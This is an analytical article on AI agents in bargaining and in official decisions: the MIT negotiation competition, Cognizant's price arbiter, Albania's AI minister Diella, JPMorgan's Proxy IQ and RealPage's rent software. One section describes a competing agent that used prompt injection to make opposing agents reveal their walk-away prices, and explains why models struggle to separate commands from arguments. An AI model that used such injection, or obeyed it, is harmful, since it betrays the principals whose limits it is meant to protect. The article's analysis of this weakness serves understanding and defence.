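The stakes were low, and people were dealing with colleagues they would see again. Nobody was trying to sell a car with a hidden fault or get a tenant to sign a bad lease. People who could lose thousands of dollars might write more careful instructions, which could make instructions matter more than they did here. They might also refuse to let an agent close a deal without asking them.

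The comparisons between stronger and weaker agents involved only Claude models. Opus and Haiku come from the same developer and may share habits, such as readily splitting the difference, that another company's agent would exploit. Anthropic says it didn't make Project Deal's marketplace especially competitive or adversarial, so the results are weak evidence of how Claude agents would cope with a rival that used prompt injection to make them reveal their principals' limits.

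## The MIT competition: more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents

In Anthropic's two markets, the choice of model mattered more than instructions about how to bargain. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which, unlike in Project Deal, every agent ran on the same model and only the instructions differed. The instructions had a large effect. In negotiations over a rental contract, the best agent earned 78% more on average than the worst.

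### One model, 197 sets of instructions

The competition attracted 278 people. About 31% said they had considerable or extensive experience of negotiating, and 19% had no background in computer science. Entrants didn't need one, because they each only had to write a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that told an agent how to negotiate.

Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted an agent to a preliminary round, where agents negotiated over a used table. After seeing how their agents had done, 197 entrants submitted final versions. The final agents had to work in any role across three scenarios: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

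All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The software instructed the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. This instruction probably explains some of the contrast with Project Deal, where volunteers could ask for a bargaining style but nobody instructed Claude to ignore its training on negotiation.

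In each scenario, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role, so no agent could do well just by drawing weak opponents. Each agent took part in 392 negotiations per scenario. The competition had 180,098 negotiations in total, including the preliminary round.

### What the scores reward

The researchers scored agents in four ways.

- Value claimed is what an agent won for its own side. In the chair scenario, a shop would buy the seller's chair for $40 and sell the buyer a similar one for $120. At a price of $90, the seller claims $50 and the buyer $30. If they don't agree, both get zero.
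- Value created is the two sides' combined total. It applies only to the contracts, which covered several issues worth different numbers of points to each side. A tenant might accept a longer lease in return for a lower rent, leaving both better off. Each side could earn up to 3,500 points, or 500 if the talks failed.
- Subjective value is the other side's satisfaction with the outcome, the process, the fairness of the talks and the relationship.
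- Efficiency is the number of messages needed to reach a deal.

The opposing agents gave the satisfaction ratings by answering a questionnaire designed for people. To check whether an AI's ratings resemble people's, the researchers had an AI read 228 transcripts of negotiations between people and guess how those people had rated them. The guesses correlated at 0.58 with the real ratings, so they are a rough guide to how a person would react.

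The first three scores overlap a lot. Completed employment contracts were worth about 4,290 points to the two sides combined and typically varied by only about 87, while a failed negotiation left them with 1,000, so value created depended mostly on how many deals an agent closed. Satisfaction was similar, since nearly all ratings after a completed chair sale were close to 5.7. An agent that closed more often than its rivals could do better on all three scores even if its deals were ordinary.

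### Warm agents closed more deals

The researchers defined warmth as friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs, and dominance as firmness in pressing one's own needs. An agent can be both warm and dominant. GPT-4.5 read each prompt and scored it from 0 to 100 for each quality. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and got similar results.

The table below uses their estimates to compare two agents whose instructions differ by 50 points of warmth but have the same dominance.

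| Scenario | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average result per side | Warmer agent's result, all negotiations | Warmer agent's result, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | $37.34 | $6 higher | $6 lower |
| Chair | 68% | $27.64 | $3 higher | $1 lower (not significant) |
| Employment | 69% | 1,634 points | 112 points higher | 33 points lower |
| Rental | 63% | 1,900 points | 226 points higher | 90 points lower |

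Warmer agents got slightly worse terms when they made a deal, but they made more deals. In the rental scenario, 50 extra points of warmth would raise an average agent's chance of a deal from 63% to roughly 74%. Each extra deal was worth far more than the 90 points the warmer agent lost on its other deals.

These differences matter over hundreds of negotiations but predict little about any single one. Warmth and dominance together explained at most 1% of the variation in what an agent earned from one negotiation to the next.

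An agent's warmth helped the other side even more than it helped the agent's own principal. In the rental scenario, the other side gained about 325 extra points when it faced an agent that was 50 points warmer. The same was true in the other three scenarios.

Dominance had a smaller effect. Dominant agents got significantly better terms in completed chair and employment deals, but not in table or rental deals. Walsh writes in MIT's summary of the research, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that aggressive agents were more likely to drive talks into an impasse. The paper's figures suggest this was because the aggressive agents were cold. Once warmth is taken into account, dominance had no significant relationship with the chance of a deal in any of the four scenarios.

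One entry, The Art of the Deal, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its instructions told it to lie, threaten and never show weakness, and other agents often walked away from it. Another, Therapist 2.0, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions told it to build rapport, learn what the other side wanted and use this to get everything it could. In one negotiation, it sold a chair and a small cushion for $126 to a buyer who knew that the shop charged $120 for the chair. The buyer's willingness to overpay also shows how weak the model was.

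### Would making an agent warmer help it?

The competition can't establish that warmth caused the better results. Every agent used the same model and faced the same opponents, so neither explains the differences in results. But entrants wrote their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may also have given better advice on other matters. The analysis adjusted for dominance but not for how detailed or sensible each prompt was.

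An agent called Loser was at the cold end of the scale. Its entire prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", and it demanded $200 for the chair and refused to change its price. Its failures make coldness look less effective in the statistics, but the instruction to negotiate badly is a better explanation for them. A more convincing test would add friendly language to a random half of the 197 prompts and run the competition again.

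Averaging only over completed deals can also make warm agents look softer than they are. If a warm agent keeps a stubborn opponent talking and gets a poor deal where a cold agent would have got none, that deal lowers the warm agent's average, even if the warm agent was no softer than the cold one in any other negotiation.

In MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), Jared Curhan, the MIT professor who led the research with Vaccaro, concludes that people who negotiate with an AI agent may still need to act like a human. That is plausible, but these negotiations had an AI on both sides. In Project Swap, where the researchers did assign the attitudes themselves, ruthless agents did very slightly better than cooperative ones. Warmth may therefore help mainly where coldness makes the other side leave. Curhan makes a similar point, telling Walsh that warmth may matter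 less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will tolerate rudeness.

The agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations with each other, so the competition didn't measure how an agent's behavior in one negotiation affects later ones. For example, a roofer who bullies a housing association's agent into a bad price may not get the contract for the next roof.

### Preparing in writing

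The overall winner, NegoMate, used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. It was prompted to analyse its role, the importance of each issue, the price range and the other side's likely priorities, and then to write a plan with an opening position, a series of concessions and a point at which to walk away. The analysis and plan were meant to stay hidden from the other side.

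A language model bases each piece of text on the text before it, so a written plan can influence every later offer. People also negotiate better when they prepare, but few would prepare fully before each of several hundred negotiations.

NegoMate came first for points earned, second for the other side's satisfaction and third for value created. With so many negotiations, these rankings are unlikely to be luck. But NegoMate is only one agent, and the researchers didn't run it without the preparation to measure how much that helped. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, so instructions like these may now help less.

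Agents that make a plan can also carry it out carelessly. In one chair sale, NegoMate decided to accept no less than $100. The buyer offered $100 and later cut the offer to $90. NegoMate then said it accepted the "offer of $100", but went on to ask for $110. The two eventually settled on $100.

### When the other side's message contains an instruction

Another successful agent used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal the worst terms they would accept, then held out for those terms. In one chair sale, the buyer revealed that it would pay up to $120 and then paid that amount, so the seller got the whole $80 that the two could have shared.

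This agent came second for value claimed but in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking because the competition scored satisfaction. Outside the competition, a seller who never expects to see the buyer again may not care whether the buyer is satisfied.

The weakness arises because the principal's instructions, the agent's private limits and the opponent's latest argument all reach the model as text. An ordinary program can have a price box that accepts only numbers, so nobody can use it to give the program new instructions. A negotiating agent can't restrict its opponent like that, because it has to understand and respond to whatever the opponent writes. The model must work out from the text which sentences are arguments and which are commands, and whose commands to follow.

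Developers can train models to give their principal's instructions priority, and newer models may resist attacks that fooled GPT-4o-mini. But an agent that treats every request as an attack would negotiate poorly, since bargaining normally involves asking what the other side can afford. According to NDTV Profit, which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic is considering how agents can judge one another's reliability without becoming ever more suspicious. It is also considering digitally signed documents to verify a user's instructions. A signature would prove where an instruction came from, but the model would still have to disregard any unsigned instructions it read.

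### Leaving the price to fixed code

Another approach is to let the agents talk but not set the price. In *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), the technology company Cognizant describes its demonstration, in which agents shop for a holiday but an ordinary program, the arbiter, makes the binding offer.

1. The buyer's side creates a mandate that states what she wants and the most she will pay. Nobody can change it afterwards.
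2. Her agents discuss options with the sellers' agents. Any prices they mention are only informational.
3. Code on each seller's side sends the arbiter a sealed bid containing the lowest price the seller will accept. The seller's language model doesn't choose the number.
4. If the seller's floor is above the buyer's ceiling, the arbiter reports that there is no agreement. Otherwise it calculates a price.
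5. The buyer approves an offer, and only then does the software hold her money and complete the purchase.

In Cognizant's example, a holiday package has a catalogue price of $1,050. The seller's floor is $910 and the buyer's ceiling is $1,000. (If the catalogue price were below $1,000, the arbiter would use that as the ceiling instead.) The two sides have $90 to divide, and the arbiter picks the price p that makes this product as large as possible:

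(1,000 − p) × (p − 910)

The first bracket is the buyer's gain and the second is the seller's. At $940 the gains are $60 and $30, and their product is 1,800. At $955 both gains are $45 and the product is 2,025, the highest possible. This price is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, for two sides with equal bargaining weights. When they have only a price to settle, it is always the midpoint between the seller's floor and the buyer's ceiling. If the seller had twice the buyer's weight, the price would be $970.

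If both sides had reported their limits of $40 and $120 honestly, the arbiter would have sold every chair in the MIT competition for $80, whereas the agents failed to agree in about a third of cases. An opponent also couldn't use prompt injection to change the arbiter's formula. The opponent might still persuade the buyer's agent to recommend the wrong package, because the agents still choose whom to consult and what to pass on.

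The arbiter can't verify the limits it receives, so either side can still gain by misstating its own, as with any mediator that splits the difference. A buyer who reported a ceiling of $920 instead of $1,000 would save $40. Cognizant acknowledges that it has no safeguard against this. Keeping language models away from the numbers prevents an opponent from talking them into a bad price, but a company can still program its software to send a false floor.

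The price can also reveal the limits that the arbiter is supposed to protect. A seller that reported a minimum of $910 and sees a price of $955 can double the price, subtract its minimum and learn that the buyer would have paid $1,000. The seller could use that the next time the buyer books. Cognizant concedes that prices can leak information, but not that they can reveal the other side's exact limit.

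The formula also considers only price, so it couldn't have handled the MIT rental or employment contracts. Cognizant lists timing, quality and cancellation terms among the things the formula ignores, and any change in what the buyer wants requires a new deal. The article describes how the demonstration works but reports no trials with real customers or dishonest sellers.

Somebody would also have to run the arbiter. Cognizant suggests using independent companies that both sides trust, and warns that an arbiter could become a bottleneck. Whoever ran a popular arbiter would know the most that each buyer was willing to pay and the least that each seller would accept.

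## Official power: Albania's AI minister and JPMorgan's shareholder votes

Cognizant's arbiter would bind only the buyers and sellers who chose to use it. But AI is now involved in government contracts, which commit taxpayers who had no part in them, and in shareholder votes, which bind the shareholders who lost. Albania's prime minister gave a system called Diella the title of minister, and JPMorgan's asset managers adopted a tool called Proxy IQ to help them vote their clients' shares.

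The two cases are useful because one party can have formal authority over a decision while another has practical authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and practical authority is the power to determine what gets decided. The board of the sixty flats has formal authority over repairs, but if it always does what its surveyor recommends, the surveyor has most of the practical authority. The three tests of whether a system runs a decision all measure practical authority: how many decisions pass through it, how hard it is to refuse its output, and what happens if nobody objects.

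### A minister for public tenders

On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system, would be minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes the job as assessing every bid independently and objectively, so that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Diella would also award all the contracts. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online platform, where it helped people obtain official documents.

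The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional", according to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* Rama insisted that it was constitutional. The dispute matters most if Diella really awards contracts, because parliament can't usefully question an avatar about them as it could a human minister. If officials make and sign the awards, Diella's title may be constitutionally odd without changing who decides.

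When Rama's government announced the post, it gave no details of how people would supervise Diella. McGill International Review later reported that the state wouldn't delegate procurement exclusively to Diella. The public record doesn't show who signs an award after Diella has assessed the bids, or identify any contract that Diella decided.

There are reasons to doubt that Diella has made any procurement decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, which suggests that an AI minister was not already running it.

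However, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, according to Charter97, though Albania's overall compliance with EU standards remained "problematic". If they are right, Diella was at least helping officials within three months of its appointment. But Charter97's summary includes neither the number of tenders nor a comparison with earlier ones, so it is weak evidence of how much Diella did.

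### The agency that controls the software

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) oversees Diella. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Koha reported that prosecutors linked the two to a criminal organisation accused of using threats to manipulate applications for contracts. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* later reported charges against both officials and two technology company owners, although prosecutors hadn't yet indicted any of them. The investigation was still open in September 2026, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

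These allegations concern AKSHI's own purchases, and Diella's development wasn't among the suspect tenders. But if the allegations are true, the people in charge of software meant to prevent bid-rigging were rigging bids themselves. That matters because an operator can change a system's instructions, choose the data it receives and decide who may see its records.

They might not have needed to tamper with the software. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* quotes the prosecutors' account of a scheme to fix the winners of AKSHI tenders in advance, partly by setting the criteria for competition illegally. Suppose a ministry wants 500 laptops and three firms could supply them. An official requires the supplier to have filled an identical order for the ministry in the past two years, which only one firm has done. An impartial AI would then reject the other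 two bids and give the contract to the official's favourite.

An AI could help by flagging suspicious requirements before the tender opened, but someone would have to act on its warnings. Impartial scoring also would not protect bidders from threats. According to bne IntelliNews, prosecutors suspect that an entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

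In November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would "soon" work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also said people would be able to check the whole process by hand, contrary to the original idea. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella introduced the new centralised procurement model in a video message. Diella's best-documented work as minister so far is presenting government policy.

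On the first test, the share of contracts that pass through Diella is unknown and may be close to zero. It is also unknown how hard it would be to refuse its output, since it is unclear whether Diella produces assessments or whether officials can set them aside. Manual checks would give losing bidders more of a chance to object, but large firms can spare someone to read every page of a tender more easily than small firms can.

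On the third test, it is unclear from Rama's remarks whether an award would wait for these checks. If it took effect unless a losing bidder objected, anyone who could frighten the losers into silence could still control the result, even if the software was fair.

### How a fund manager votes other people's shares

Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on matters such as executive pay, mergers and proposals from other shareholders. Each share normally carries one vote. Most investors don't attend the meeting but vote by proxy, which means authorising someone else to cast their votes. When people invest through a fund, the fund's manager usually votes instead of them.

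This gives large managers a lot to vote on. In 2025, JPMorgan's asset managers voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). At ten minutes per proposal, reviewing them would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than 13 working weeks for each of the 31 people on its stewardship team. Portfolio managers share the work and many proposals are routine, but few people could read everything.

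Investors have long paid proxy advisers to do much of this reading. These firms research companies, recommend how to vote and help with the logistics. Banking Dive reports that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis together have more than 90% of the market. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* notes that large investors often adapt or override the recommendations, so JPMorgan was unusual in giving up the advisers' research as well.

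By the 2025 voting season, staff at JPMorgan's asset manager no longer saw the advisers' recommendations. In January 2026, the firm introduced Proxy IQ in an internal memo, and from 1 April it stopped using the advisers' research and data on US companies, except where a conflict of interest or the law required it. Proxy IQ therefore replaced the advisers' research more than their recommendations.

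Politics may have encouraged JPMorgan to drop its proxy advisers. Adams (2026) notes in *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors* that President Trump issued an executive order against ISS and Glass Lewis on 11 December 2025, less than a month before the memo. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had also criticised the firms for years. The decision is therefore poor evidence that Proxy IQ gives better advice.

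### What Proxy IQ does, and where people decide

Accounts differ on how much Proxy IQ does. J.P. Morgan Asset Management says it uses AI to help assess filings, gather data and summarise research from more than 3,000 US annual meetings. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Proxy IQ will manage voting and give portfolio managers recommendations. The law firm Paul Weiss goes further, saying that JPMorgan will rely on internal AI tools to "make voting decisions".

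Reported figures for the assets involved also vary. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, puts the firm's managed assets at more than $7 trillion. The company's own figure of $7.3 trillion covers all client assets in its asset and wealth management business, including money it doesn't manage. The asset manager oversees $4.3 trillion, of which about $1.28 trillion is in company shares. Some of its mixed funds may hold shares too, but Proxy IQ's research covers only US companies, so it doesn't apply to much of the $7 trillion.

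J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) set out a process in which people have the final say on most votes.

1. A committee of senior staff approves voting rules each year. Some rules fix the vote in advance. For example, the asset manager votes for proposals to limit a board to 15 members.
2. Staff can override these rules. An employee called a proxy administrator reviews the reasons, keeps a record and can send the question to the committee.
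3. Executive pay, mergers and contested elections need a judgement on each case. The administrator decides whether portfolio managers must look at a vote or whether past experience is enough to settle it.
4. Portfolio teams can disagree and vote their clients' shares differently. They split their votes on 2,198 proposals in 2025.

The description of this process mentions neither AI nor Proxy IQ, so Paul Weiss's wording is probably too strong. Outside firms also still transmit the voting instructions for every company, and they may decide the vote when the only holders are certain index funds, which track a market automatically. This seems inconsistent with JPMorgan's claim in the memo, quoted by The Daily Upside, to have ended "any reliance on external proxy advisors" in US voting.

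### A tool without a title

Proxy IQ does better than Diella on the first test because its research covers more than 3,000 meetings. If each meeting had about ten proposals, the average across all the meetings where the asset manager voted in 2025, Proxy IQ would cover about 30,000 proposals a year. But it doesn't necessarily determine the vote on each proposal it covers.

Staff seem free to reject the tool's output, but doing that well takes time because someone has to go back to the company's filings or speak to its directors. For US companies, the investment staff who make voting decisions now review only research produced in-house, so they can't compare the tool's summary with one from ISS. They could therefore miss an error that comparing two independent summaries might have exposed.

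If nobody objects, a rule written by people often determines the vote, but an AI that supplies the facts can still change the result without recommending anything. The asset manager generally withholds its vote from directors who attend less than 75% of board and committee meetings without a valid excuse. Suppose a director attended 15 out of 20 meetings, exactly 75%. If an AI summary recorded only 14, her attendance would appear to be 70%, and the rule would count against her.

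Contested votes get more human attention. In 2025, an activist investor tried to win four seats on the board of Phillips 66, an American energy company. JPMorgan's staff met both sides and studied filings and media appearances, so an AI summary would have been one of several sources. They supported two of the investor's four candidates, one of whom won a seat.

The tool's influence is therefore probably greatest on routine votes, which are rarely close. Many shareholder proposals also fail by a wide margin. Their average support in 2026 was 27.9% (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). A manager with 5% of the votes could raise that to about 33% by changing sides, and the proposal would still fail. The tool could matter more if it influenced which votes got human attention. For example, an administrator who relied on a summary that left out a dispute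 might never pass the vote to a portfolio manager.

None of this shows that Proxy IQ controls JPMorgan's voting. The asset manager reports that it opposed company management on about 10.5% of proposals in 2025, but those votes came before it had fully switched to the tool, and it hasn't published how often staff reject the tool's suggestions. JPMorgan could test the tool's influence by recording each suggestion before staff vote, then having other staff research a random sample of the same proposals without the tool. If staff using the tool voted as it suggested much more often than the other staff reached the same conclusions, the tool would have considerable practical authority.

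Still, Proxy IQ may well affect more decisions than Diella does. It can do so without formal authority if busy people use its summaries. Diella's title gives it practical authority only if officials act on its assessments.

### An AI representative for every investor

JPMorgan votes for what its staff think is in clients' long-term interests, which may differ from what the clients would choose. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving each investor in a fund an AI representative that votes as that investor would. The design, which they haven't tested, would move voting decisions from the manager's staff to AI models of individual clients.

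Some managers already let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, such as one based on religious values, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot run by Vanguard, one of the largest managers. Another proposal is an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors who would discuss the ethical questions and write guidelines for the manager. Fulay and colleagues think this could produce well-considered views but would leave out the particular preferences of almost everyone else.

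In their scheme, an investor tells her AI representative about her background and her views, and can update or correct them later. For each proposal, the AI estimates the probability that she would vote yes. The fund weights these estimates by how much each person has invested:

estimated support = sum of (investor's share of the fund × probability that she would vote yes)

Suppose a fund has two investors. Ana owns 60% of it and has a 40% probability of voting yes, while Ben owns 40% and has a 70% probability. Estimated support is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52, or 52%. But if the software first rounds each probability to a definite vote, Ana counts as a no, Ben counts as a yes and support is 40%. Fulay and colleagues allow either method. They also let the fund cast all its votes with the majority or divide them in proportion. If it follows the majority, rounding switches all its votes from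 yes to no, although the investors' views are the same. Whoever chooses the method therefore has some practical authority over close votes.

Fulay and colleagues also hope the AI could eventually predict how Ana would vote if she had time to study the proposal. This has the same problem as predicting how deliberation would change someone's mind, because the AI could be right about investors like Ana in general but wrong about her.

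The paper considers the risk that investors would stop paying attention and lose influence, but argues that most small investors have so little influence now that an AI trained on their views might increase it. This argument is stronger for shareholder votes than for a residents' meeting, because the AI would mostly replace a fund manager's judgement, not the investor's own participation.

But the AI would need to learn what investors want, and most of them may not say. Even if ten times as many people took part as in Vanguard's pilot, 80% would still not give their preferences. The fund could leave their shares unvoted, but then the other 20% would control all the votes the fund cast. It could vote the shares itself, as managers do now. Or the AI could guess from the little information it had, which would risk repeating Habermolt's problem of agents that sound alike.

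Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives "incorruptible", the same word that Rama used for Diella. A bribe may be useless on a model, but it might work on the people who choose the model's instructions, its data and how it treats silent investors. The paper proposes telling each investor how her AI voted and why, which would help her catch a vote she disagrees with. But outsiders would need to see the calculation for the whole fund to catch a biased method of adding up the votes.

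## RealPage: rent recommendations from software that landlords shared

Proxy IQ advises one company, but a tool that advised many competing companies could also weaken the competition between them, even if each kept the final say. Renters and the US government accused RealPage, a Texas software company, of weakening competition between landlords. RealPage collected private data from competing landlords and sent them recommended rents. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the White House, estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that landlords used RealPage's pricing software for nearly one in four US rental flats in buildings with five or more units.

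### From private leases to a recommended rent

RealPage sells three pricing products. Two of them, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used competitors' confidential records, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The third, Lease Rent Options, used figures that each landlord entered. The statement and the government's complaint describe how the first two worked.

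1. The software gathered applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the programs that landlords used to run their buildings.
2. In AI Revenue Management, one statistical model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat. Two others predicted how likely existing tenants were to renew.
3. Every night, the software compared a building's lettings with its forecast. It used competitors' data to estimate how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent.
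4. In the morning, the property manager saw a recommended rent for each floor plan. She could accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter her own.
5. The software turned the floor plan's rent into a rent for each flat, again drawing partly on competitors' data. Even a landlord who rejected every recommendation could therefore end up with rents that reflected her rivals' private information.

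These models produce forecasts and prices. Unlike the language-model agents in the MIT competition, they can't haggle, follow instructions in ordinary language or be manipulated by prompt injection. RealPage's software advised landlords, but a landlord could set it to accept its own recommendations, which let it decide rents within limits.

### Two landlords and one adviser

Suppose Lee and Moss each own 110 similar flats on the same street and can charge either $1,500 or $1,600 a month. The table shows how many flats each would let and what they would earn.

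| Rents | Lee | Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | 100 flats, $150,000 | 100 flats, $150,000 |
| Lee charges $1,600, Moss $1,500 | 88 flats, $140,800 | 106 flats, $159,000 |
| Both charge $1,600 | 96 flats, $153,600 | 96 flats, $153,600 |

If they decide separately, both charge $1,500, because each earns more at that rent whatever the other charges. But if they hire the same adviser to maximise their combined income, it will recommend that both charge $1,600. Lee and Moss then earn $307,200 together instead of $300,000, without ever having to speak to each other. Their tenants each pay $100 more, and eight more flats stand empty.

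The same thing could happen even if the adviser tried to maximise each landlord's income separately. Suppose Lee and Moss have followed the same software for years, so their rents have usually risen together. Lee's records would suggest that he loses four tenants when he raises his rent by $100, but he would lose twelve if he raised it alone. An adviser that relied on those records would recommend $1,600.

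Either landlord could still earn $5,400 more by going back to $1,500 while the other charged $1,600, so the higher rents last only if both keep following the advice.

### Rejecting a recommendation took more work

The government alleged that RealPage made this more likely by making recommendations easier to accept than to reject. A property manager could accept all of them at once, but had to justify each rejection separately, and preferring another price wasn't a good enough reason. If RealPage's pricing adviser disagreed with the property manager, the dispute went to her regional manager.

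Landlords could also turn on auto-accept, which by default approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. On a rent of $1,500, that allowed an increase of $120 in a week without anyone reviewing it. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn the feature on with a limit of 0%. At that limit it would change no rents, but the advisers would later only have to persuade the landlords to raise the limit.

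Landlords still often departed from the recommendations. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it, and by that measure landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

RealPage has argued that landlords were always free to refuse its recommendations, and these figures support that. But the figures don't measure how much the recommendations influenced rents. A manager who meant to leave the rent at $1,500, saw a recommendation of $1,600 and settled on $1,550 would count as having rejected it, even though it led her to charge $50 more. A manager who ignored the software might still set a rent within 5% of its recommendation, because rents rarely change much from one day to the next. It would be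 more informative to ask managers for their preferred rent before showing them the recommendation, then measure how much they changed it.

By the three tests of whether a system runs a decision, RealPage's software came closer than Diella or Proxy IQ. It covered a large share of the market, rejecting its recommendations took effort, and its default settings could change a rent if nobody intervened.

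### How much did rents rise?

The most detailed estimate comes from Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They identified which management companies had adopted pricing software and matched this to rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They had to separate two possible effects of the software, helping each landlord respond faster to the market and recommending the rents that suited its users as a group.

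Evidence for the first effect comes from the recession of 2008–2010, when landlords with the software charged lower rents than similar landlords without it and filled more of their flats. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and filled fewer. Either effect could explain the higher rents in the recovery, but coordination alone wouldn't explain the lower rents in the recession.

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by estimating how renters in ten cities chose between buildings, then testing whether rents fitted better with landlords each maximising their own profit or maximising their joint profit. The joint-profit model fitted better for landlords who used the same software, at least until RealPage bought Lease Rent Options in December 2017. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software.

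The paper estimates that the extra cost averaged $25 a month per flat in 2019, across about 4.2 million flats. That comes to roughly $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion.

The Council of Economic Advisers reached a higher figure for 2023: $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total. According to its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024), the council started from two numbers in an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. A building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 4.8% of its tenants if it does so alone, but only about 1.9% if every building does the same. The council assumed that landlords who shared software fell between the two, depending on how many flats in their area used it. If a quarter did, these landlords would lose about 4.1% of their tenants after a 1% increase, and losing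 fewer tenants would make it profitable to charge more.

The $25 figure is probably more reliable for the period it covers, because it uses data on individual buildings, while the council had only averages for whole metropolitan areas. The two figures share assumptions about how renters behave, so neither independently confirms the other. The council thinks its total is too low, since landlords without the software can raise their own rents when their rivals do. The council was part of an administration that was suing RealPage, although it says it did the analysis independently of the lawsuit.

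Some economists think coordination may have only a small effect on rents. Most apartment buildings are nearly full, according to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. If Lee raises his rent and Moss has no empty flats, Lee's tenants can't move to Moss's building, so Lee gains little if Moss raises his rent too.

Shared data can also change rents without any coordination. A landlord who learns from her rivals' records that demand is strong might raise her rent out of self-interest alone. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes a way to distinguish this effect from coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim say that they tested whether rents looked coordinated, that they had no access to the algorithms, and that they can't judge whether anyone broke the law.

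RealPage argues that its software lowered rents. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said that the private data included rents "typically lower than advertised rents" and that using it led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025). AAMD, a landlords' trade body, makes a similar case in *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, noting that the programs recommend cuts when flats sit empty. The recession results support the claim that such software can lower rents, but they don't show that competitors' private data was necessary. The software could also have lowered rents in bad years and raised them in others.

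### What the government's settlement allows

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. They accused RealPage and the landlords of illegally sharing sensitive information and using the software to align prices. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, since rivals couldn't match its store of private data.

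The settlement that the department proposed on 24 November 2025 lets RealPage keep selling its software under new rules.

- When it calculates a rent, the software may use public information and the owner's own private data, but generally not a competitor's. There are two narrow exceptions. A building without enough history may borrow data from one in another metropolitan area, and the software may make limited use of surveys conducted before 30 September 2024.
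- When RealPage trains its models, any private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease. Data that is 16 months old automatically counts as inactive, because few leases last that long.
- RealPage's current models can't distinguish between areas smaller than a state. Any future model trained on private data can't distinguish between areas within the country at all.
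- Landlords must set their own limits for auto-accept, and RealPage can't require or reward acceptance. The software must also let rents fall below its price floor by the same percentage as it lets them rise above its ceiling. The complaint had alleged that recommendations could go above the ceiling but never below the floor.
- A monitor chosen by the department and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment itself lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

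These rules deal directly with private data and pressure to accept recommendations, but they may do less about competitors sharing an adviser. It could still appear from Lee's own records that he would lose only four tenants by raising his rent, because Moss raised his at the same time on advice from the same software. The department could look for this, since it can inspect the code and ask how it sets prices, but the settlement doesn't forbid competitors from using the same software.

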